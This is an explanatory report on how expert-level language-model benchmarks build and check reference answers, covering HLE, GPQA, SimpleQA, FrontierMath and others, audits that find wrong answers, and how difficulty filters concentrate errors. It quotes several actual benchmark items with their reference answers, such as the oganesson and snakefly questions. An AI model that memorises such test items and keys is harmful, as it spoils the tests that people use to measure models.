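# Evaluation design for expert-domain language model benchmarks: reference answers, abstention scoring and reasoning audits

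## What an expert benchmark measures and how a point can be lost

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions and a rule for scoring the responses. Developers and researchers use benchmarks to compare large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many older benchmarks stopped being useful as the models improved. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported that the leading models already answered over 90% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a popular test covering many academic subjects. When every strong model scores that high, the test hardly distinguishes between them. Researchers responded with expert benchmarks, for which chemists, physicians, mathematicians and other specialists write questions at the level of graduate study or research. In the simplest case, a model's score is the share of its responses that match the specialists'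 answers.

A model can lose a point on an expert benchmark because it was wrong, because the specialist who wrote the reference answer was wrong, because the question has no single answer, because the response was scored incorrectly, or because the model declined to answer. The total score is the same in each case, although people usually read it as a measure of what the model knows.

### From the author to the published score

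An item is a benchmark question together with its reference answer, rationale and grader. The item's author writes the question, the reference answer (the answer counted as correct, also called the gold answer or the key) and the rationale, which is a written solution or justification. The grader is the procedure for deciding whether a response matches the reference answer. Grading can be done by string comparison, code, a person or another language model. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) also lists "ground truth" as a name for the reference answer, though this is a strong term for an answer written by one specialist.

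The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. The process from writing its questions to scoring the answers is well documented. In one published sample question, the model has to give the number of paired tendons supported by a small oval bone within the tendon of a hummingbird's tail muscle.

The contributor submits such a question with its answer, a rationale, an academic subject, and their name and affiliation. Software then applies a difficulty filter before any reviewer sees the question. It puts the question to several leading models and rejects an exact-answer question like this one if any of them gives the reference answer. Phan and colleagues logged over 70,000 submission attempts, of which about 13,000 passed the filter. One to three reviewers with graduate degrees then score each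 remaining question and suggest revisions. In a second round, the organisers and a smaller group of trained reviewers choose which questions to include.

A developer testing a new model gives it the question and asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A second language model then compares the answer with the reference. In the original evaluation this was OpenAI's o3-mini, whose instructions included the words "do not attempt to solve the problem". The response about the hummingbird therefore earns its point by matching the author's answer. If the author miscounted the tendons, a grader that follows its instructions will not detect the error. The published score is the number of matches divided by the number of questions.

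Five other benchmarks come up often in this subject. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes GPQA as 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts designed to resist a web search. Its 198-question Diamond subset is now a standard test of leading models. FrontierMath is a set of 338 original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* covers 295 of them, and a harder fourth tier covers the other 43. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 grading criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. A list of criteria, each worth points, is called a rubric. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, whose 4,326 short factual questions need no specialist training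 but whose grading separates declined answers from wrong ones. LAB-Bench tests practical tasks in biology research, such as searching the literature, reading figures and finding the fault in a laboratory protocol. Laurent, Bou and colleagues revised and enlarged it in *LABBench2* (2026).

### Who can check an answer

Anyone who can do arithmetic can check the answer to a school word problem. Obscure facts are also fairly easy to check if they are on a web page. When Wei and colleagues had another person answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions, the answers matched the reference answers 94.4% of the time.

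On GPQA, skilled people from outside a question's field scored 34%, compared with 25% for blind guessing, even though they had free use of the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Specialists who held or were pursuing doctorates in the field scored 65%, or 74% excluding mistakes they recognised in retrospect. A careful outsider is therefore unlikely to spot a bad reference answer, and a specialist who disagrees with a reference answer may be wrong.

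Time is the other constraint. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take days. At a day each, reworking all 338 would take one mathematician more than a working year, even if that person could cover every branch. HLE's organisers told reviewers that a review should take three to five minutes on average and did not expect them to verify a rationale fully if that would take longer than five. The reviewers mostly checked whether a question was well formed, hard and plausible, rather than whether its answer was right.

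Adding reviewers helps, though they do not always agree. In a later review of HLE questions in biology, chemistry and health, Phan and colleagues found expert disagreement on about 18%. The figure would have been 25% if a single dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question. In several cases, one reviewer confirmed the answer from a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed. HLE also admits questions that rest on a contributor's own laboratory experience, and outside reviewers may find no published source to check some of these against.

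Medicine has the same difficulty. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) traces about 82% of the variation in physicians' disagreement to the particular case and very little to some physicians being stricter than others, so choosing physicians more carefully would not remove much of the disagreement. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a case lacked information that someone could have supplied. Such missing information explains only about 3% of the variation, though, and most of the rest has no known cause.

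### Five ways to lose a point

An invented question from pharmacology helps to keep the causes apart:

*A doctor injects a drug into a patient's vein. The liver enzyme CYP3A4 accounts for 80% of the drug's clearance and the kidneys for the other 20%. A second drug blocks CYP3A4 completely. By what factor does the patient's total exposure to the first drug rise?*

Clearance measures how fast the body removes a drug. For a drug that goes straight into the blood, total exposure equals the dose divided by the clearance. With the enzyme blocked, 20% of the clearance remains. Exposure rises by a factor of 1 / 0.2, so the answer is 5.

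| Cause of the lost point | Definition | In the invented question |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | The item is sound and the model's answer is wrong. | The reference is 5. The model reasons that losing 80% of clearance adds 80% to exposure, and answers 1.8. |
| Wrong reference answer | The question has one correct answer and the reference is a different one. | The author made that same slip and entered 1.8. The model answers 5. |
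| Undetermined item | The wording, supplied material and available evidence do not single out one correct answer. | The author wrote "gives a patient a drug" and did not mention the vein. The reference is 5. The model assumes a tablet and answers 10. |
| Grader error | The response agrees with a correct reference and the grader fails to recognise it. | The model answers "an increase of 400%", which is the same thing. A string comparison finds no 5. |
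| Non-answer | The response does not commit to an answer. | The model replies that it cannot give a factor without knowing the dose. |

The model's answer of 10 to the undetermined version follows from a plausible assumption about how much of the drug CYP3A4 destroys. A swallowed drug passes through the gut wall and the liver before it reaches the general circulation, and the enzyme destroys part of it on the way. If the enzyme normally destroys half, blocking it doubles the amount that arrives, which combines with the fivefold fall in clearance to give a factor of 10. A different first-pass loss would give a different factor, and the question doesn't include enough information to determine which is right.

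A model error and a wrong reference answer look almost the same in the results, since both appear as a mismatch between two numbers, such as 1.8 and 5. Someone has to work through the pharmacology to find out which number is wrong. Both can also be wrong, as when a model answers 3, the reference says 1.8 and the correct answer is neither. Correcting the reference would then not earn the model the point.

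Undetermined items also occur in much simpler material than this. Wei and colleagues found a question about the distance between two cities that did not specify driving or flying, and one about the year John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at an exhibition, though it was there in both 2014 and 2015. Two reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

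Grader errors can be just as mundane. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI gives no point to a response that does not state its letter in the required form, so a model with poor formatting can score below random guessing. The model then loses a point for ignoring a formatting instruction, on a question that was supposed to measure chemistry. Language model graders also make mistakes. In the check of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, the grader marked 56 of the human answers wrong, and 15 of those were right. For HealthBench, *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) gives the model grader's agreement with physicians as 0.709 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is about as well as physicians agree with each other.

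A non-answer is an abstention if the model declines because it is uncertain or lacks information, and a policy refusal if it declines because the developer's safety rules forbid an answer, regardless of whether the model could answer correctly. FrontierMath gives zero for both a wrong answer and no answer, so its score doesn't show whether a model lost points by guessing wrong or by not answering.

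SimpleQA counts unattempted questions separately, so it can report both coverage, the share of questions a model attempts, and accuracy on those attempts. Among the 2024 models that Wei and colleagues tested, GPT-4o attempted 99% of the questions and got 38% of the whole set right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted 65% and got 29% of the whole set right, but it was right on 44.5% of those it attempted. Which result is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

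A model can only abstain sensibly if it can estimate, at least roughly, when it is likely to be wrong. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 75% confidence, three-quarters of them are correct. Phan and colleagues found very high calibration errors, between 73% and 89%, in the models they tested for HLE's release. Some of this overconfidence comes from the difficulty filter, which selected questions that models of that generation got wrong. Wrong reference answers also make the models look more overconfident, because a confident, correct answer is then scored as a confident mistake.

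### Whether the score supports the claim

Even if every reference answer were right and every grader reliable, the score might still not support the conclusions people draw from it. This further requirement is called construct validity, a term from psychological testing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a construct is a quantity that nobody can measure directly, as they can height. Reasoning ability and medical competence are both constructs. One check is whether scores on different tests of the same construct rise and fall together. Another is whether those scores can be distinguished from scores on tests of something else.

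*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about what it is meant to measure. It breaks this inference into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve the problems and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer. The resulting scores support a claim that one model is better than another at school mathematics much more directly than they support a claim about logical reasoning in general.

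Bean and colleagues studied how well benchmark authors handle this chain by searching 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, from 2018 to 2024. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the 445 benchmark articles that met the criteria. Of these, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they meant to measure, though 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Exact matching was at least part of the scoring in 81.3%. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid. Two reviewers coded each of 46 articles, and their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.524 out of 1, so the percentages are approximate. The sample also excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it ends before HLE and HealthBench appeared.

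LAB-Bench and its successor show how much a change of task can affect a score. The original used multiple-choice questions and gave the model the figure it had to read. In the successor, the model often has to write its own answer and sometimes has to find the paper first. Accuracy fell by 26% to 46%, depending on the model and the type of task. Many of the questions are also new, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of the format, but Laurent and colleagues attribute it to the more realistic framing. Anyone who had used the earlier scores to predict how useful a model would be in a laboratory would have expected too much.

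Human baselines need the same care. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* puts the best model, GPT-6 Astra, at 96.3% and cites 65% for experts with doctorates, but the 65% comes from the full GPQA set. The Diamond subset keeps only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The model's 3.7% shortfall is about seven of the 198 questions, few enough for a handful of faulty questions to matter.

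### What rests on the scores

Companies use benchmark results to guide development and to advertise their models. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to obtain one high score on the ARC-AGI benchmark. Regulators have begun to use benchmarks too. Under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk.

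Safety evaluators use expert benchmarks to estimate whether a model knows enough to be dangerous. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assesses the risks of a programming model, in part by comparing its LAB-Bench results with those of human experts and similar open models. In such an assessment, a low score is reassuring. A capable model can lose points because of a wrong reference answer, a faulty grader, or a refusal that a determined user could get around, and evaluators may then underestimate what the model knows.

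## How reference answers to specialist questions are made

A reference answer has to be correct, complete and the only right answer to the question as worded, and someone other than its author has to be able to check it. An answer can meet some of these requirements and fail others. In the invented question about the drug and the blocked liver enzyme, a reference answer of 1.8 would be complete, and any pharmacologist could check it in a minute, but it would be wrong.

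Completeness matters most when the answer is a list. One of HLE's sample questions gives a verse of Psalm 104 in Hebrew and asks for every closed syllable (one that ends in a consonant sound). If the author's list leaves one out, a model that finds them all will not match it.

Whether a question has only one right answer depends on its wording. Wei and colleagues told SimpleQA's question writers to ask in which city or at which company Barack and Michelle Obama met, rather than just where they met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right answers to "where". The answer also had to stay the same over time, so a question about a character's partner in a television series had to name the season.

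Benchmark makers try to meet these requirements in several ways, which differ mainly in how much of the author's work someone else repeats.

### Reviewing the author's answer

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) relies on the question writer's own answer, which other specialists then review. Each question had to be original, precise and hard to look up. Nearly 1,000 people at more than 500 institutions contributed questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. Phan and colleagues attracted them with a $500,000 prize pool, which paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

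The difficulty filter was slightly more lenient with multiple-choice questions, which could pass even if one model answered correctly, because that model might have guessed. In either format, a wrong reference answer makes a question more likely to pass, because a model that solves the problem correctly will be marked wrong.

According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the HLE paper, the first round of review reduced the 13,000 questions that passed the filter to about 6,000. The organisers and expert reviewers then approved 2,500 of these as the public questions. They also kept a private set to check whether models did well on the public questions only because they had been tuned to them.

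First-round reviewers judged whether a question was hard enough, usually at graduate level, whether it had one objective answer, and whether a web search would find that answer. They also had to confirm that the models had answered incorrectly, since the automatic comparison sometimes failed to recognise a correct response. Legal questions needed a date, such as "as of 2024", because the law changes. In philosophy and psychology, reviewers usually looked for a book, a paper or a standard theory in the rationale.

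Reviewers did not have to verify an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes. They scored each question from 0 to 5. The score descriptions cover difficulty, originality and the revisions needed, but do not cover whether the answer is correct. Reviewers who doubted the answer could choose a separate "Unsure" mark.

Reviewing 13,000 questions one to three times, at three to five minutes per review, takes between 650 and 3,250 hours. Having one specialist solve every submission from scratch, at an hour each, would instead have taken 13,000 hours.

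Before releasing HLE, its organisers recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full. The organisers, the students and the original question writers then discussed each suspected error until they agreed. They found recurring weaknesses, such as open-ended wording and answers that depended on rounded numbers, and the organisers removed or revised similar questions elsewhere in the set. After a second audit, on 200 new questions, the organisers estimated expert disagreement at 15.4% for the public set.

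HLE's review process therefore shows that other specialists found a question suitable for the benchmark. But for most of the 2,500 questions, the author may be the only person who has solved the problem. Some of the multiple-choice questions also have less definite answers, because they ask for the most plausible option. A reviewer can rank such options without being able to prove that the best one is true.

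### Solving the question again

A stronger check is to have another specialist try to solve the question independently. GPQA used two experts per question, and they gave the question writer's answer 65% of the time. The other 35% is a mixture of experts' mistakes and faulty questions. People outside the field also tried the questions. Their low scores show that the answers are hard to look up, but only the experts' agreement is evidence that the answers are correct.

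GPQA's Diamond subset is meant to exclude questions with faulty reference answers by requiring that both experts chose the question writer's answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* gives a further condition, that most of the non-experts must have answered incorrectly. Only 44% of GPQA's questions meet both conditions.

A rough calculation shows how well requiring two experts to agree with the author's answer filters out errors. Suppose each expert picks the correct option 65% of the time and is otherwise equally likely to pick any of the three wrong options. If the author's answer is right, both experts will choose it in 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42%, of cases. If it is wrong, each expert has a 0.35 / 3, or about 12%, chance of picking that same wrong option, and both will do so in about 1.4% of cases. If one in ten of the authors' answers were wrong to begin with, only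 about 0.4% of the answers both experts agreed with would be wrong.

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that expert mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong options. GPQA uses wrong options designed to be tempting, and an expert who learned from the same textbooks as the question writer may make the same mistake. If every expert mistake fell on the writer's wrong answer, both experts would endorse it in about 12% of such cases, and about 3% of the surviving answers would be wrong. Independent solutions therefore protect well against one person's slip but less well against a mistake that is common in the field. On the same assumptions, the rule also discards 58% of the questions whose answers are right, because a mistake by either expert is enough to remove a question.

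Estimates for the real Diamond set leave more doubt than this. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of correct and flawed solutions to expert questions, cites an estimate that between 74% and 100% of Diamond's reference answers are correct. As the paper notes, the lower figure is probably too pessimistic, because OpenAI's o3 had already matched 87.7% of the reference answers. Artificial Analysis measured 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that few reference answers are wrong, unless the models have learned the published answers or make the same mistakes as the question writers. Even so, experts working on *FindTheFlaws* judged some of the questions incorrect or indeterminate, and the project excluded them.

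Rechecking GPQA's reference answers requires specialists again. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) ranked questions by how suspicious the pattern of many models' answers looked, and flagged six of 165 GPQA questions. On those six, stronger models tended to converge on an option other than the reference answer. The study still counted all of GPQA's reference answers as correct, because non-experts could not reliably check them.

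### Matching answers and sources

A similar check costs less for questions about ordinary facts, because the second person does not need a doctorate. For SimpleQA, one hired annotator wrote a question and an answer and linked to a web page that supported the answer. Another annotator answered the question without seeing the first one's answer, and also judged whether the question had a single indisputable answer and whether that answer would stay the same over time. Wei and colleagues dropped the question if the two answers differed or if the second annotator doubted either point. The annotators' links also had to include at least two different websites.

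ChatGPT flagged drafts that had missing units or several possible answers, lightly corrected the grammar, and decided whether the two annotators' answers matched.

In the later check of 1,000 finished questions, 41 of the third annotator's answers did not match the reference after allowing for the grader's mistakes. Thirteen of these were the annotator's errors, such as misreading a source or giving only the year when the question asked for the month and year. The other 28 pointed to faults in the questions or reference answers, so Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA is faulty.

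Two websites are not always independent sources. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, and a second site may have copied from it.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions, mostly for reasons other than wrong answers. It removed questions that shared a source page, as well as near-duplicates such as most of the 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. It also dropped questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their content, and then rebalanced the topics and answer types, which left 1,218 questions at that stage.

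They looked for conflicts between sources only after that, using several models with web search alongside the original links. They removed 101 non-numerical questions that were ambiguous or whose sources pointed to different answers, and corrected others where they could. They also removed 44 numerical questions because their sources' values were not all within 5% of the reference answer.

These 145 removals are 12% of the questions examined, four times the overall fault rate of 3% that Wei and colleagues estimated. The figures are not directly comparable, since a conflict between sources does not prove that the reference answer is wrong. Also, when choosing which of several similar questions to keep, Haas and colleagues had favoured those that leading models missed, which are more likely to be faulty. But the difference suggests that 3% understates the fault rate among SimpleQA's harder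 questions.

Haas and colleagues also gave numerical answers an acceptable range. The reference longitude of Lilongwe, Malawi, is 33.7738, and any answer from 33.7586 to 33.8022 now counts as correct. On the same 1,073 questions, this step raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4%. (The score averages the share of all questions answered correctly and the accuracy on attempted questions.) Overly exact references had therefore caused almost two points of the model's shortfall. The clean-up made the benchmark easier overall, so they finished by discarding 73 questions that all the leading models answered correctly.

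### Checking answers with code

In mathematics, a program can do part of the checking. Epoch AI requires a model to submit its FrontierMath answer as a short Python function that takes no input and returns a mathematical object, often a whole number or an algebraic expression, within 30 seconds. A computer can check that object without interpreting prose.

The answer format limits which problems the benchmark can include. The commentary *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that FrontierMath makes grading easy by using only problems whose answer is a whole number or another easily described object, such as a matrix. This excludes problems that ask for a proof, although proofs are much of what research mathematicians produce.

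Code compares answers exactly, but a person still supplies the reference answer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, mathematicians wrote and vetted the benchmark's problems, which range from undergraduate to research-level mathematics. If a mathematician drops a factor of two, the program will compare every response to that problem with a wrong answer. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a revised version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

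Code gives a much stronger guarantee when it tests the model's answer directly. A program can confirm the prime factors of a large number by multiplying them together, even if nobody knew the factors beforehand. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a separate collection of open problems, which mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve. The collection includes a problem only if a program can verify a proposed solution. Since these problems have no reference answer that could be wrong, the remaining risk is that the program tests for something slightly different from what the problem asks.

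A program can also work out the reference answers. *VeRA* (2026) does this for new variants of existing mathematics questions. This approach doesn't work for GPQA Diamond, whose answers come from experts, so language models validated the answers to 871 variants of its questions instead. Sixteen models averaged 79.3% on the original questions and 79.4% on the variants. The variants were evidently about as hard as the originals, but the similar scores are weak evidence that the variants' answers are correct, because the tested models may make the same errors as the models that validated the answers.

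### Taking answers from published texts

Benchmark makers can also take an answer from a paper, a book or a database, so that anyone can check it against the source. LAB-Bench does this for questions about the biology literature and biological databases, and gives the model an option to answer that there is insufficient information. If the source is wrong, the reference answer may be wrong too. When a later experiment overturns a published result, a model that answers from the newer work may lose the point, unless the question asks what the original paper reported.

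Tying a question to its source is especially useful in fields where authorities disagree. *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues, 2026) introduced IslamicTurathBench, a set of 3,465 Arabic questions on classical Islamic scholarship. Three professors chose 35 works from over 12 centuries, covering law, theology, Sufism and four other fields. A researcher with a master's degree read the works closely and picked passages that contained a testable idea. She then had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft questions from each passage, discarded the unsuitable drafts and edited the rest. The professors reviewed the results in their areas of expertise.

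Recognised scholars in this tradition can give different but equally valid answers to the same broad question. Where necessary, the question therefore names the work, author or school whose answer is required. The model earns the point by reporting what a particular school of law held, whether or not another school would agree, and a reader can check the answer against the text. For 32 questions that still had more than one right answer, the reference is a list of acceptable responses.

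Gaben and colleagues also used models to find weak questions before they finalised the benchmark. They flagged 462 questions because leading models all scored poorly on them, two language model graders disagreed sharply, or the question did not seem to fit the passage supplied with it. Experts re-examined these questions, found 350 sound and corrected the other 112, or 3.2% of the benchmark. Most of the 112 needed clearer wording or a revised reference answer, and many needed both. In 12 multiple-choice questions, the wrong option had been marked as correct.

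The other 3,003 questions did not get this second check, so at least 3.2% of the questions were faulty. The screening would tend to miss a question if the models' answers contained the same mistake as the reference answer. This could easily happen because a Gemini model drafted the questions and a newer Gemini model was used in the screening.

### Comparing cost and independence

| Method and example | Cost | Independence from the author | Typical failure |
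|---|---|---|---|
| Author's answer plus review (HLE) | A few minutes of a specialist's time per review | Low: reviewers see the answer and need not solve the problem | A plausible wrong answer passes |
| Independent solutions (GPQA) | High: several people attempt each question, two of them specialists | High, though experts may share a misconception | The experts repeat the author's mistake, or a sound question drops out because one of them slips |
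| Matching answers and sources (SimpleQA) | Low: annotators need no specialist training | Moderate: the second annotator works blind but may use the same websites | Ambiguous wording, or two sources that copy the same error |
| Comparison with an answer by code (FrontierMath) | Cheap to grade, expensive to write and vet | Depends on the vetting; the code adds none | Exact comparison with a wrong answer |
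| Verification of a solution by code (FrontierMath's open problems) | Someone must write a reliable verifier for each problem | High: there is no author's answer | The program tests something other than what the problem asks |
| Answer from a published text (LAB-Bench, IslamicTurathBench) | Moderate: someone has to read and select the passages | The source is independent, but the author's reading of it may be wrong | The source is mistaken or outdated, or the question does not name it |

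Specialists' time usually limits the choice between checking more items and assigning more reviewers to each. *Tampered ML* (2026) tests whether language models can judge machine learning research, using pairs of an original study design and a tampered version. Few experts were available to validate the pairs, so the researchers assigned one reviewer to each of 210 items instead of several reviewers to fewer items. With three reviewers per item, the same 210 verdicts would have covered only 70 items.

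The reviewers, who did not know which design had been tampered with, preferred the original in 123 items and the tampered version in 73, and called the other 14 unclear. The researchers read the reviewers' written reasons and spot-checked their verdicts. But when a single reviewer prefers the tampered design, either the item is faulty or the reviewer is mistaken, and determining which requires at least one more specialist.

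## Why reference answers are wrong, and how often

Older and easier tests contain wrong reference answers too. Gema, Leang and colleagues rechecked part of MMLU by hand for *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2025) and released the result as MMLU-Redux. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as evidence that benchmark errors can change model rankings. MMLU's questions came largely from existing exams and practice tests and weren't chosen to be hard for language models. Many expert benchmarks select questions for that difficulty, which makes wrong reference answers much more common among the questions they include.

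### The FutureHouse audit

FutureHouse, which made LAB-Bench and builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, tested its tools on HLE's biology and chemistry questions and noticed that some reference answers looked wrong. It published an audit on 23 July 2025. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), the audit covered the 321 text-only questions in the two subjects. An agent called Crow and independent subject experts compared each reference answer and its rationale with published research. The literature supported about half of the answers and contradicted about 30%. The remaining 20% or so were "nuanced", meaning the verdict depended on interpretation.

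The LessWrong post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025) puts the share of contradicted answers at 29 ± 3.7% (95% confidence interval). That interval looks too narrow. If the 321 questions are treated as a random sample, the usual formula gives about ±5 points, and the margin would be wider if experts judged only some of them. The interval also excludes uncertainty about the verdicts themselves, which matters when a fifth of the questions could be judged either way.

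One of the disputed questions asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. HLE's reference answer is oganesson, an artificial element that physicists first made in 2002. It sits below radon in the last column of the periodic table, with helium, neon and the other noble gases. The question's author presumably reasoned that a few atoms in a laboratory must be rarer than any natural noble gas.

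FutureHouse objected to a reference answer that gives oganesson as the rarest noble gas, because only five atoms of it have ever existed and nobody has measured their properties. Calculations predict that oganesson would be a solid, and some chemists argue that it is too reactive to count as noble. Published tables of the Earth's noble gases, including one from 2002, leave it out. A model that answers radon, the rarest noble gas found in nature, is marked wrong.

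The reference answer is right only if "noble gas" means every element in the column and "terrestrial matter" includes atoms that lasted about a millisecond. The question doesn't define either term, so it may be better to call the item undetermined than to call its reference answer wrong. An audit that checks whether published papers contradict the answer will count undetermined items and wrong answers together.

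### The HLE authors' reply

In response to this audit, Phan and colleagues revised the HLE paper to include their estimate of 18% disagreement in biology, chemistry and health. The single-dissent rule gives 25%, and they describe this rule as close to FutureHouse's method.

Comparing the two rates shows roughly how much the procedure matters. The fuller review cleared seven of every 25 questions that a single dissent would have flagged. If a fuller review rejected the same share of FutureHouse's objections, FutureHouse's 29% would fall to about 21%. The remaining three-point difference is within the sampling error of FutureHouse's figure.

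The two groups also applied different standards. FutureHouse checked whether answers conflicted with peer-reviewed papers, but an answer based on a contributor's own experiments can contradict the literature and still be right. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, some outside reviewers misunderstood multiple-choice questions that ask for the most plausible option. They looked for a source that supported the answer on its own instead of comparing it with the other options.

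This defence works better for some questions than for others. One HLE item asks what adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, "have been recorded feeding on", and its reference answer is nectar. The rationale rules out three options because they name species found only in New Zealand, where there are no snakeflies. That leaves nectar and fungus, and nectar is probably the better guess. But the question asks what people have recorded, and FutureHouse found no record of a snakefly feeding on nectar. A study of stomach contents from dead insects in the wider group found aphids and occasionally pollen, but no nectar. This is fairly weak evidence against the answer, since a liquid would presumably leave less to find.

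Each procedure has a bias. Phan and colleagues argue that a fair review needs several reviewers and a rebuttal from the question's author. The author may know of a paper that the reviewers missed, but also has a reason to defend the answer. FutureHouse had an interest in showing that its literature-search tools could find errors. Experts can also disagree about a correct answer or all accept a wrong one, so neither figure is strictly an error rate. The two reviews suggest that about a fifth of HLE's biology and chemistry answers are doubtful.

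A later check in physics avoids some of these difficulties. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) studied how well models check each other's reasoning on 99 HLE physics questions. They kept only text questions that needed several steps of physical reasoning and had an exact answer, so nobody had to choose the most plausible option or settle an obscure fact. They found that the reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible for 16 of the 99 questions.

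| Review | Questions | What counted as a fault | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology, text only | Published research contradicts the answer | 29% |
| Phan and colleagues, single dissent | Biology, chemistry and health subset | At least one reviewer disagrees | 25% |
| Phan and colleagues, fuller review | The same subset | Disagreement remains after several reviewers have weighed in | 18% |
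| Phan and colleagues, general audit | Sample from all subjects | Expert disagreement | 15.4% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 99 in physics, exact answers only | Answer is incorrect or unphysical | 16% |

With only 99 questions, the physics figure could easily be off by seven points, so the lower three rates are compatible with one another, although they measure slightly different things. All of them are several times the rate of faulty questions that SimpleQA and IslamicTurathBench report for their own benchmarks, which is about 3%.

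### How a difficulty filter concentrates errors

A difficulty filter can turn a small error rate among submitted questions into a large one among accepted questions. An error rate of one in six would be surprising from HLE's contributors, who were mostly academics writing about their own fields, but their rate across all the questions they submitted may have been lower.

Suppose contributors submit 10,000 questions, 5% of which have wrong reference answers. A filter runs models on each question and rejects it if their answer matches the reference. The models solve 80% of the valid questions. On a question with a wrong reference answer, they give that same wrong answer 2% of the time.

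The models solve 7,600 of the 9,500 valid questions, so the filter removes those and keeps 1,900. They match the reference on only 10 of the 500 questions with wrong reference answers, so the filter keeps 490. The accepted set then has 2,390 questions, of which 490, or 20.5%, have wrong reference answers, up from 5% before filtering.

Better models make the result worse. If they solve 95% of the valid questions, only 475 valid questions get through, along with the same 490 that have wrong answers. The share of accepted questions with wrong answers rises to 50.8%, even though the contributors were as careful as before.

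In general, let *w* be the share of submissions with wrong reference answers, *s* the share of valid questions the models solve, and *m* the chance that they match a wrong reference answer. The share of accepted questions with wrong answers is

*w*(1 − *m*) / [*w*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *s*)]

The numerator counts the questions with wrong reference answers that pass the filter, and the denominator adds the valid questions that pass. The filter raises the error rate whenever *s* is larger than *m*, that is, whenever models are more likely to agree with a right reference answer than with a wrong one. This should be true of any model worth using as a filter. The next table holds *m* at 2% and varies the other two parameters.

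| Wrong answers among submissions | Models solve 50% of valid questions | Models solve 80% | Models solve 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.7% | 13.2% | 37.7% |
| 5% | 9.4% | 20.5% | 50.8% |
| 10% | 17.9% | 35.3% | 68.5% |

### Testing the assumptions

The starting error rate of 5% is a guess, since nobody has published an audit of HLE's raw submissions. It is not obviously too high, because the finished SimpleQA and IslamicTurathBench benchmarks have error rates of about 3% even after other people checked the questions, and HLE's questions are harder to write.

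By HLE's own numbers, its filter stopped about 81% of contributors' attempts. If 5% of the attempts had wrong reference answers and the models had a 2% chance of matching a wrong answer, then the models solved about 86% of the valid questions, and 26% of the questions that reached human reviewers had wrong answers.

The later stages would then have had to reduce the share of questions with wrong answers from 26% to the roughly 15% that the general audit found. For that, a question with a wrong answer had to be about half as likely as a sound one to survive the reviews and clean-up. Reviewers who spend five minutes on a question and rarely solve it might plausibly manage that. That doesn't confirm the 5%, though, because a different starting rate combined with stricter or laxer reviewing would fit just as well.

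One question could also account for several attempts, because contributors could change a rejected question and submit it again. HLE encouraged this in some cases. For example, when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the guidelines suggested changing details such as the number of answer choices. The calculation still works if *w* is the share of attempts with wrong answers. But each change gives the author another chance to make a mistake, and that mistake may be why the question finally gets through.

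The 2% estimate for the chance of matching a wrong reference answer is probably too low. If each of the six models that HLE used on text-only questions had an independent 2% chance, at least one would match about 11% of the time. On multiple-choice questions with five options, even a random guess matches a wrong reference answer a fifth of the time.

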